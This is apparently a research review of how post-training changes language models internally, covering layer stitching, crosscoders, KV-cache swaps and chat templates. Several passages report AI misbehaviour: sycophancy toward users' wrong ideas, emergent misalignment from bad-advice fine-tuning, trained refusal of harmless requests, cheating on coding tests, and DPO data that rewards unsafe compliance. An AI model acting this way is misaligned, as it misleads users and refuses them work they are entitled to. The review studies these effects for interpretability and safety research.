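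The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT part of Dolci, the open dataset used for OLMo 3, and trained a sparse autoencoder on general web and chat text. They used the autoencoder to compare the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci's preference data. They predicted that groups of related features that were more active in the preferred answers would become more common in the model's replies after DPO. They then ran DPO and compared the replies from before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompts were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

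Some preference pairs in Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety test after DPO than after SFT. It also became more sycophantic about physics, adopting a user's speculative ideas when it should have corrected them. This is consistent with OLMo 3 7B, which also became more sycophantic during DPO, although the base model here was Llama.

The close fit doesn't show that DPO created no new features. A fixed dictionary can represent replies only with the features it already contains, so it would miss a new feature or represent it as a mixture of old ones. The measure also reflects the text of the replies more than the mechanism that produced them.

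In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues taught traits such as cheerfulness and conflict avoidance by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts in the SFT data and generating new pairs of preferred and rejected answers for 5% of the prompts in the preference data. They had computed a direction for each trait in a model trained on the unaltered SFT data. When they steered with that direction during training, the model learned much less of the trait. Steering already made cheerful answers more probable, so training did not need to change the weights as much to produce them. The result suggests that an SFT model already has usable directions for such traits and that further training uses them. A base model would be a stronger test, since SFT may have created or altered the directions.

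### Why most of a dictionary transfers

These results have to fit with a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model can usually rebuild the tuned model's states too, using the features it learned from the base model. If post-training had replaced most of the base model's representations, the autoencoder would fail to do this.

Results from the crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B support that finding. Of the 73,728 features it learned with BatchTopK, 62,373 (about 85%) were shared by the base and chat models, and 134 (about 0.2%) were chat-only. Minder and colleagues also found that states in the tuned model tend to be larger, so it represents many shared concepts more strongly. By these numbers, post-training re-weights existing features far more often than it creates new ones.

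The evidence on direction is less certain. Among the shared features, 61% had a cosine above 0.9 between the two models' vectors. The remaining 39%, or about 24,000 features, differed by roughly 26 degrees or more. But in the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9. Both crosscoders compared the same two models, so the gap must come from how the crosscoders were trained. Both also started with the same vectors for the two models, which could make the directions look more alike than they are. The 39% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of concepts that post-training rotated.

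Transfer can also succeed even when post-training has made the changes that matter most to users. Reconstruction error is averaged over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with refusing requests or consoling users. A feature that is active only on dangerous requests contributes almost nothing to that average, yet it can determine whether the model refuses. Neither a transfer test nor a crosscoder trained on one middle layer measures how later layers use a feature.

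## Exchanging layers between base and tuned models

Model stitching runs the early layers of one model followed by the late layers of another, so researchers can study how later layers use what earlier ones compute. Two unrelated networks usually need a trained adapter layer between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joins vision models with such a layer, and also inserts it into the unmixed models to check whether the extra layer alone improves them. A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the late layers of either can usually process the output of the other's early layers without an adapter.

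Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, moved internal states between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. The models had to track which object was in which box. A set of 72 attention heads that solved this task in LLaMA 7B also reproduced at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions, and moving these heads' states from a fine-tuned model into LLaMA improved its answers. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. These results don't show whether a change in the late layers works by itself or depends on changes that training made in earlier layers.

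### Four combinations of early and late layers

Zhou tests this by running all four combinations of base or tuned early layers with base or tuned late layers. Both models first continue the same plain prompt, always choosing their most probable token, until they disagree. At that point, each combination gets a score:

Y(early, late) = logit(tuned model's token) − logit(base model's token).

A logit is the score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Raising Y by 1 multiplies the odds of the tuned model's token against the base model's by about 2.7.

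The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's can then be measured twice:

Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base

C is the interaction. If C is near zero, the new late layers work equally well on either model's states. If it is positive, they work better on the tuned model's states.

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, placing the boundary at about 60% of the network's depth. Half of the 600 prompts were ordinary conversation, and the rest concerned formatting or safety. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.759 logits after base states and 2.439 after tuned states, so

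C = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680.

The same late layers raised the odds of the tuned model's token about 2-fold after base states and about 11-fold after tuned states. On base states, they kept only 31% of their usual effect. C was positive in every pair, from 1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 in Mistral 7B.

C stayed positive in all five families when Zhou moved the boundary anywhere between 40% of the depth and the final layer. The choice of token mattered more than the boundary, since the interaction was 56% as large at random later disagreements as at the first one. The figure of 1.680 is therefore too high for a typical disagreement.

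### What a positive interaction means

A simplified model shows what C measures. Suppose the late layers only multiplied the incoming state h by fixed weights w, so that Y = w · h. Then

C = (w_tuned − w_base) · (h_tuned − h_base).

The interaction, C, is zero if post-training changed only the states or only the late layers. A positive C therefore means that post-training changed both, in ways that reinforce each other. This is evidence against the simplest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which only the last steps before the output change.

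C can be nonzero even if no computation moved, because re-weighting on both sides of the boundary is enough to produce it. Suppose post-training raises a state from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) and changes the weights reading it from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Then C is 0.4, although the model still represents and reads the concept along its old direction. The formula is also symmetric, so one could equally say that the new early layers depend on the new late ones.

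Experiments that compare only two of the four combinations do not answer this question. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, inserted states from the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base model, one layer at a time. On 80 pairs of answers, states from the middle layers shifted the base model most toward the answers people preferred. This experiment compares Y(tuned, base) with Y(base, base), so it does not show whether the tuned model's late layers use these states in a new way.

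Zhou's companion study, *The Convergence Gap*, measures something closer to tone. Putting the base model's late feed-forward blocks into tuned Gemma 3 4B lowered a score for sounding like an assistant from 4.733 to 3.929, while putting in its early blocks barely changed it (4.751). Blind judges preferred the unmodified model's replies in 94.7% of comparisons. Late blocks clearly matter for an assistant's manner in this model. But the study compared late blocks only with tuned early layers in place, so it does not show that tuned late blocks could give a base model the same manner. The score also measures the assistant's general register and does not isolate warmth or politeness.

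### Mathematics tuning and instruction tuning

Zhou found that a large change in the late layers does not always need more support from earlier ones. The clear exception was OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits when they received states from the base model's earlier layers and 3.275 when they received states from its own. This effect was larger than that of the instruction-tuned models' late layers, but the interaction of −0.154 was not reliably different from zero.

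Zhou then compared seven models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 mixed prompts and the same boundary at layer 19 of 32.

| Tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B | C |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.570 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.646 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tülu 3, final | 2.202 |

More training does not always produce an interaction. Zhou also continued the base model's pretraining on code or biomedical text. The model got better at predicting such text, but the interactions on the mixed prompts were only −0.002 for code and 0.018 for biomedical text. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already provide what OpenMath2's late layers need, while following general instructions requires more new computation in the early layers. The released models differ in too many ways to test that explanation.

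The three Tülu checkpoints come from one training run, and 58% of the final interaction appeared during DPO. This percentage does not establish the size of DPO's contribution, because each checkpoint disagrees with the base model at different tokens and the three scores therefore cover different events. C also grows if a model's logits become more extreme, as they often do in post-training. The ratio of Δ_base to Δ_tuned would avoid this scale problem.

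### The same answers with different cues

To isolate one property of training, Zhou trained two versions of each model to give the same answers to different cues. Each answer took one of four forms: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. One version was trained with ordinary instructions that named the form, and the other with arbitrary codes, such as "DAX", that meant nothing to the base model. Both versions used the same problems, answers, number of examples and training settings.

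| Base model | Training run | C, ordinary instruction | C, code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

Both versions followed their cues at least 99.8% of the time on new problems, but learning from codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons. The average increase was 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The size of the increase is uncertain because it varied threefold between runs of the same model. In Llama, most interactions were negative even with codes, so the tuned late layers usually worked better with states from the base model.

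The likely reason is that the base model's early layers already distinguish a request for JSON from a request for XML, so late layers can learn to act on that difference. An arbitrary code has no meaning to the base model, so the early layers have to learn to connect it with an answer format.

By the same reasoning, sympathy triggered by the user's distress might depend less on changes to the model's early layers than sympathy triggered by a template token. Base models already represent distress, but a template token is almost as arbitrary to them as "DAX". Zhou's main comparison gave both models plain prompts, so it would miss much of what depends on the template.

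### Judging who wrote a text

Zhou's score shows that two models prefer different words, but not whether either one correctly uses what it represents. Laubrock tested this with a judgment that has a known answer, whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions judged chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

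The score for each text was log P("AI") − log P("human"), taken from the model's next-word probabilities. The AUC is then the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and sensitivity is

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.83 gives about 1.35. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores. A general habit of answering "human" lowers every score equally and leaves d′ unchanged, so it cannot explain a negative value.

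Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The d′ of the base models' answers ranged from −0.68 to 0.60, with one exception at 1.64. On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change across model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), which would lower the AUC of a model that starts at chance from 0.50 to about 0.41.

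The mean change across three wordings of the prompt was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording. In 23 of the 36 conditions with the original plain prompt, the model gave the same final answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the decline reflects the order of the underlying scores more than the number of wrong answers.

The change mostly happened during SFT. On the textbook summaries, the d′ of Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed there. In OLMo 2 7B, it fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and hardly changed afterwards. One exception was OLMo 3 Instruct, whose d′ on the chats fell only after DPO. C grew at a different stage in Tülu, but C covers any words on which two models disagree, while d′ here covers a single judgment that preference training may not affect.

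### Swapping layers and swapping positions

To find which weights were responsible for the decline, Laubrock combined layers from the base and SFT checkpoints. The table shows Apertus's d′ on two judgments, including the one on negated statements that the base model got wrong and the SFT model got right.

| Judgment | Layers below the cut | Base | SFT | Base early, SFT late | SFT early, base late |
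|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of summaries | 8 of 32 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 | −0.50 |
| Truth of negated statements | 8 of 32 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 1.21 |
| Truth of negated statements | 12 of 32 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 1.33 | 4.15 |

In Apertus, the decline in d′ for authorship came entirely from the early layers, and the late layers partly offset it. Replacing the first 8 base layers with SFT layers lowered d′ by 0.93 when the late layers were base and by 0.63 when they were SFT. Replacing the late base layers with SFT layers raised d′ by 0.16 when the early layers were base and by 0.46 when they were SFT. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the decline, and the first 16 base layers were enough to undo it.

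However, some hybrids did better or worse than both of their source models. For example, Apertus with only its first layer taken from the SFT version reached a d′ of 0.73. Hybrids stayed close to the original models on factual statements, which SFT had changed little, but small disturbances matter less there because those judgments were far from chance. On the chats, the first 16 SFT layers reproduced the effect of SFT in both models, but the first 8 did not in either. Stitching therefore identifies weights that can transfer the difference to another network, but the difference itself may arise only in later layers.

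At layer 16, moving the states of the summary's own tokens between the base and tuned checkpoints changed almost nothing. Moving the states at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. The SFT version of Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when given the base model's states at these later positions, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when given the SFT version's.

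Laubrock repeated the exchange at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, the text's states did not transfer the difference at any of these depths. In Apertus, they transferred roughly a quarter to a half of it up to layer 12, and nothing from layer 14 on. In the lower layers of both models, part of the difference was also in the instruction before the text. From mid-depth onward, the difference was located after the text in both models.

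### How an early change can leave the text intact

It may seem contradictory that the change begins in early layers but leaves the representation of the text alone. The same weights process every position, but a change to them need not affect every position equally. Suppose tuning adds a matrix u qᵀ to the weights W of an early block. The block's output for a state h becomes

(W + u qᵀ) h = W h + (q · h) u.

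If q · h is near 0 for the text's tokens and 1 for the question's, the text's states stay the same and the question's states shift by u. If W computes attention queries, the question's tokens now retrieve different information from the same text, such as how formal it is. This can change everything computed from the question, even though a probe on the text detects nothing new.

The probe results fit this account. Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. The probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at the text's positions, but 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the top third of the network. The small loss is informative mainly for the chats, because probes on the other texts often scored near the maximum.

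Patching at layer 16 alone would be inconclusive. By then, the question's states already contain information from the recipient's own text states at lower layers, so replacing the text states may come too late to have an effect. The exchanges at lower layers reduce this problem, and their results support an intact text representation in OLMo 2 but not fully in Apertus. A stricter test would replace the text's states at every layer up to a given depth, which Laubrock did not do.

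This is good evidence that post-training changes the readout, but it does not fit the usual picture of a readout at the end of the network. The superficial alignment hypothesis correctly predicts that most of what the model represents about the text survives post-training, but it is wrong about the location of the change if it confines it to the late layers.

### Negated statements and the opposite result

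Post-training improved judgments of negated statements, mostly through weights in layers 9 to 16. As the table above shows, the SFT version of Apertus kept its improvement when its first 8 layers were replaced with the base model's, but lost most of it when the first 12 were replaced. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the states after the statement carried the improvement from about mid-depth onward.

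The models differed in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, putting the SFT version's states for the statement alone into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12. The same exchange transferred at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma figures are less certain because the Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False".

The default prompt puts the question before the statement, so OLMo 2 might have encoded the statement differently only because the question had already specified the task. Laubrock therefore put the statement first, and the statement's states still transferred 75% of the improvement at layer 12. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even when no question precedes it. This is clear evidence against the hypothesis that post-training doesn't change how a model encodes the prompt, though it comes from one model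 and 100 pairs of statements. In this case, the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding without being retrained.

### Two thousand labeled examples

The training data may explain why SFT helps with negation but harms judgments of authorship. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contain nearly 2,700 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts. Their labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. Another version learned an unrelated yes-or-no judgment about the same texts. The table gives the d′ of the answers after fine-tuning.

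| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Formality stereotype | Random labels | Unrelated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on news and textbook summaries but pushed them below chance on chats. The features that mark news as AI-written tend to indicate the opposite in chat messages. A probe fitted to news in the base model also misclassified the chats, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for those trained on random labels. Fine-tuning apparently taught the models to answer from a signal the base model already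 represented, even on texts where that signal was misleading.

Probes on the text's token positions transferred between the base model and the fine-tuned versions with almost no loss, so this experiment changed the readout under controlled conditions. It does not explain the decline after OLMo 2's official SFT. The version with no added judgments stayed close to the base model, perhaps because it was trained on only about 2% of the original conversations, using small adapters instead of updating all the weights.

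### An exchange test for agreement

Neither Zhou nor Laubrock measured empathy or politeness. The closest exchange experiment concerns agreement with the user. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied misleading cues, such as a user's wrong suggestion, in *Many Biases, One Circuit*.

Their results change the interpretation of the group's earlier comparison, where base models other than Qwen rarely gave in to misleading cues. In chat format, four of the six base models answered almost no questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, base models gave in often, and tuning significantly lowered the rate in four of the six families. Fine-tuning base Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 generic assistant examples, none with misleading cues, raised its rate of giving in in chat format to that of the Tülu SFT model. Giving in to the user in chat format can therefore be a side effect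 of learning to answer as an assistant.

To see what tuning had changed, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the responsible attention heads into tuned models. The tuned models gave in about as often as before. But copying the SFT model's early layers into the base model made it give in more. The difference therefore seems to lie partly in the input these heads receive from earlier layers. That would also fit the stronger opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in tuned Llama.

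They also compared checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and found that a user's suggestion had more influence after this stage. The researchers then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, changing nothing else. This moved the suggestion's influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tülu, some random sets of layers initially had as large an effect, but those sets included the layer with a head that passes the cue on. When the researchers excluded that layer and the others already implicated, all 20 random sets in each model moved the influence less than 30% of the way.

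### What a test of empathy or politeness would need

Sympathy has no correct answer, so d′ cannot be carried over directly. Researchers could instead write pairs of messages that make the same request with and without signs of distress, and score each hybrid by

Y = log P(sympathetic opening) − log P(neutral opening).

The average of Y over all messages would measure the hybrid's default warmth, and the difference in Y between distressed and neutral messages would measure how much it responds to the user. The interaction should be calculated separately for each measure, because post-training in Claude mostly shifted emotion vectors by the same amount whatever the user wrote. For politeness, the openings could be courteous and curt versions of the same answer, and the messages could be courteous and rude requests.

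The score would be meaningful only if base models gave both openings a reasonable probability. Both models should get the same plain prompts, with the chat template tested as a separate condition. People should also rate full replies from the hybrids, since a reply can open warmly and then turn cold. A control behavior that starts at a similar level and that post-training didn't change would show how much combining layers from two models affects the results by itself. Checkpoints from a single training run could then show when the change happened.

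To separate how a model encodes distress from how it uses that encoding, researchers could replace the tuned model's states for the user's message with the base model's at every layer. If the replies stayed as sympathetic as before, post-training would not have needed to change how the model encodes distress, even if it had changed the weights of the earliest layers.

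## Prompt positions that carry tuned behavior

Laubrock swapped the states of chosen tokens one layer at a time. Swapping the KV cache instead replaces the tokens' keys and values at every layer at once, which separates how a model processes the prompt from how it writes the answer.

### Twelve trained behaviors

Loos and Eberle taught 12 behaviors to Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, training a separate copy for each behavior. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment compares chat models with their further fine-tuned copies.

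Four of the behaviors are conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks only for a number. Another four are dispositions. Three copies of the model learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice, which tends to make a model give harmful answers on other topics too. A fourth learned to confirm whatever users said about geography, and the researchers tested it on false claims in other fields. The last four are capabilities: turning shipping lists into records in a house format, converting sentences into trees of labels, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

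The researchers varied how much of the cache they exchanged. At the lowest level, the receiving model got the donor's cache for every prompt token except the last, which it processed itself. At the next level, it got the donor's cache for the whole prompt. At the highest level, the exchange also included the answer. The receiving model generated each word with its own weights, and the donor then supplied that word's keys and values for later steps.

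When the original model used a copy's cache, it generally adopted the convention the copy had learned, although Qwen2.5 wrote in lowercase in only about 48% of answers. Dispositions also transferred, especially when the exchange covered more positions. The Qwen2.5 copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the copy's cache for both prompt and answer. Giving the copies the original's cache removed most of their conventions and dispositions, but sycophancy was harder to remove and generally required exchanging more positions.

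The results differed for capabilities. With the copies' prompt caches, the original models could not produce the records or label trees, and could only partly transcribe pronunciation. Most copies kept their capabilities when they used the original's prompt cache. Exchanging the answer's cache as well damaged the records and the trees, but 17% to 41% of the tree outputs ended in repetition loops, so some of that loss reflects a general breakdown.

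### Sufficient and relied upon

The copy's cache is sufficient for a behavior if the behavior appears often when the original's weights generate the answer using that cache. The copy relies on its cache if the behavior appears rarely when the copy's weights generate the answer using the original's cache. Loos and Eberle sorted the behaviors by the results of these two tests.

| | Copy relies on its cache | Copy does not rely on its cache |
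|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | German, lowercase, refusal, sycophancy, misalignment, step-by-step reasoning in Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment in Qwen when the exchange leaves out the last prompt token | Records, label trees, both pronunciation tasks |

For most behaviors, most of the effect comes from either the processing of the prompt or the weights used during the answer. Misalignment in Qwen at the lowest level of coverage needed both, similar to the positive interactions Zhou found between early and late layers. Llama's step-by-step reasoning persisted after either exchange, but the original Llama already reasoned this way fairly often, so this is a weak example of a behavior stored twice.

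The result for capabilities covers only what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache, so a cache might be able to hold more. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained cache entries directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

### Jumps at fixed tokens

To find out which prompt tokens mattered, the researchers extended the exchange one token at a time from the start of the prompt. After k tokens, they scored the receiving model's next-word probabilities by

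s(k) = D_original(k) / (D_original(k) + D_copy(k)),

where each D is the average KL divergence from one of the two unmixed models. A score of 0 means that the predictions match the original's, and 1 means that they match the copy's.

When the original Qwen2.5 received the copy's cache, the scores for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two of the misaligned copies rose sharply within the system prompt. Some jumps came at template tokens, others at the word "Qwen" and the comma after it. The user's message usually added little. The template tokens between the message and the answer, especially the last one, added a further shift, which was large for dispositions.

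Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt. Its conventions and dispositions shifted almost entirely at the nine tokens between the user's message and the answer. The original model still scored only 0.02 to 0.17 when it used the copy's cache up to the end of the user's message.

The score can change when the predictions move away from both models, and it doesn't measure whether a freely written answer shows the behavior. It also depends on the order of the exchange. A later token gets credit only for what earlier tokens have not already supplied, so tokens in a flat stretch may still carry tuned behavior.

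The tokens at the jumps were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can "write" a behavior into positions that the model always sees, which would explain the difference between conventions and capabilities. A copy trained on German should answer in German whatever the user asks, so one fixed change at one fixed token can work for every example. A fixed change can't produce the correct label tree, because that tree differs for each sentence.

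Tokens before the user's message cannot contain any information about it, so they can carry a general policy of refusing but not a judgment that this particular request is dangerous. This also limits what we can learn about ordinary refusal from blanket refusal.

The explanation remains untested, since the researchers did not train copies on varied system prompts to see whether the behavior moved elsewhere. In related work, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*) trained chat models to show behaviors such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under different fixed system prompts. At one layer, they then restored the states from before this training, either at the system prompt and the start of the user's turn or at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Behaviors that stayed tied to their training prompt depended more on the first group of tokens, while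 behaviors that spread to other prompts depended more on the second. Both groups were constant during training, so constancy alone cannot determine which tokens carry a behavior.

### When training changes more of the weights

How much a copy relies on its cache also depends on how hard it was trained. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 answered in German at the lowest level of coverage.

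| Training of the copy | Learning rate | Copy's weights, original's cache | Original's weights, copy's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | about 0% | 78–97% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% | 78–97% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% | 78–97% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 92% | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% | 21% |

The range for LoRA covers all the learning rates tested. With gentle training, German depended entirely on how the copy processed the prompt. With stronger training, the weights used to write the answer could also produce German on their own. At the highest learning rate for full fine-tuning, the cache carried little of this behavior.

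Full fine-tuning behaved roughly like LoRA at eight times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, LoRA copies stopped using German without their own prompt cache, while fully fine-tuned copies still used it in 60% to 62% of answers. In tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama, fully fine-tuned copies given the original model's prompt cache still showed conventions in 62% to 100% of answers and sycophancy in 45% to 80%, compared with 0% to 47% and 9% to 24% for LoRA copies.

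This makes it risky to extend the main result to ordinary post-training, in which developers usually update all the weights on broad data. The same visible behavior can depend on a few prompt tokens after one training run and barely depend on them after another. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (2026) offers a more direct test. As Loos and Eberle report, it reused base models' caches in their tuned versions. Most of the tuned models became more harmful, so at least some of their safety depended on how post-training had changed prompt processing. Reusing values had a larger effect than reusing keys, which suggests that the information the tokens carried mattered more than how much attention they attracted.

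### Safety behavior in the template region

Ordinary refusal requires information about the request, which several tuned models seem to collect at the template tokens just before the answer. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared what the last prompt token attended to in harmful and harmless instructions of the same length, using six tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

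When instructions were harmful, many attention heads shifted their attention from the user's words to the template. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one. Attention patterns don't show whether the model uses what it attends to, so Leong and colleagues also measured how information from each region affected an internal signal of whether the model would comply. Information stored at the template tokens had a much larger effect than information read directly from the instruction, and a small number of heads accounted for much of that effect.

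The template tokens can get this information only from the user's words, so the finding shows where the last token gets the result, which may not be where the model detects harm. Such a difference would fit the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal described in *Minionese*.

The token position that carries a behavior does not identify the weights that produce it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weight matrices from safety-trained models into their unaligned counterparts and traced refusal mainly to feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network. This is compatible with a role for the template tokens, since attention could bring information about the request to those tokens and feed-forward blocks could turn it into a refusal signal there. Copying more blocks sometimes lowered the refusal rate, so their contributions did not simply add up.

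Leong and colleagues did not test base models. A base model also predicts the next word from the state at the last token, so it too may gather information about a request just before the reply begins.

### Switching the template on and off

A simpler way to test the template is to leave it out. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) did this with eight pairs of base and tuned models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 2 9B, and measured how they wrote about themselves. One prompt was "What does it feel like to be you?" A language model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim to experience something. Disclaimers are relevant to empathy because they include statements that the model cannot truly understand the user.

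| Measure | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies claiming experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference, from 0 to 2 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

On plain text, post-training raised the disclaimer rate by 24 percentage points, and adding the template raised it by another 17. Post-training also made claims of experience more common on plain text, but they almost disappeared with the template. In all eight tuned models, the template made disclaimers more common and claims of experience less common.

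Maczan did not run the base models with the template. A template names one speaker as an assistant, and that word might lead a base model to produce more disclaimers too. If it did, part of the 17 points would come from the meaning of the template's words rather than from post-training. A system prompt describing an assistant increased refusals in Pythia 12B, a base model.

In three of the tuned models, Maczan computed a direction from the difference between middle-layer states with and without disclaimers. The table shows the share of replies that contained a disclaimer when the model was steered along this direction at every generated token.

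| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction on plain text raised the disclaimer rate to at least the level the template produced. As a control, Maczan steered with a random direction of the same length. It had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points, while subtracting the real direction lowered it by only 10. The drop from subtracting the real direction in Qwen is therefore no evidence that this direction controls disclaimers. The increase from adding it is more convincing because the random direction had the opposite effect. Testing a larger set of random directions, as Laubrock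 did, would show whether this random direction was unusual.

Maczan compares the template's effect to adding a fixed vector. Steering with a fixed vector can produce a similar disclaimer rate, but this doesn't show that the template normally works that way. One vector is also unlikely to explain the template's effects on both disclaimers and claims of experience. The directions for the two had cosines of 0.17 to 0.44, and subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered disclaimers but left claims of experience mostly unchanged.

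### Moved there or triggered there

When a behavior depends on template tokens, post-training may have made the model compute it at those tokens, either by moving a computation from other tokens or by adding one the base model lacked. The template tokens may instead only trigger a way of responding that the model can also produce without them.

The template seems to trigger disclaimers that tuned models can already write. Without it, tuned models still wrote disclaimers three times as often as base models, and a push at the answer tokens could replace the template's contribution. Loos and Eberle's results suggest the same about the conventions they studied. With the copy's cache, the original chat model wrote German or refused harmless requests while its own weights stayed unchanged, so the cache can only have activated what those weights could already do. Loos and Eberle also compare the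 cache to learned steering and note that an explicit instruction would have produced many of the same behaviors. But their original models had learned to refuse in post-training, so this does not show that a base model already has the same ability.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that, on harmful requests, aligned models' word probabilities differed from base models' mostly at the first few tokens of the answer. Even a base model was likely to continue safely once an answer began with the words of a refusal. The template tokens might therefore only need to make the opening words of a refusal probable, and abilities from pretraining could supply much of the rest.

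The case for relocation is stronger for the decision whether to refuse or console. To refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones, or to console only users who are upset, a model must carry information from the message to the start of its reply. Post-training might have taught the model to collect this information at the template tokens, and many of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found were active mainly on such tokens. Claude's base model, however, already showed a caring profile of emotions at the colon before the reply, so that position helped set the tone before post-training.

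Patching the base and tuned versions of a model on the same plain "User" and "Assistant" layout could distinguish the two accounts. Researchers could take pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user is distressed and swap the cache between them, first at the user's words and then at the tokens that open the reply. If the opening tokens carried the information about distress in the tuned model, while the base model read it directly from the user's words, post-training would have moved the information. If the opening tokens carried it in both models but affected only the tuned model's reply, post-training would have changed how the information is read out.

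## System prompts and personas: changed representations or changed outputs

Developers can change a tuned model's manner without further training by writing a system prompt. Ha and colleagues found that an instruction increased expressed sympathy more than steering did, and Loos and Eberle traced some trained behaviors to the system prompt's tokens. Neither experiment shows whether an instruction changes how the model represents the user's message or only how it replies.

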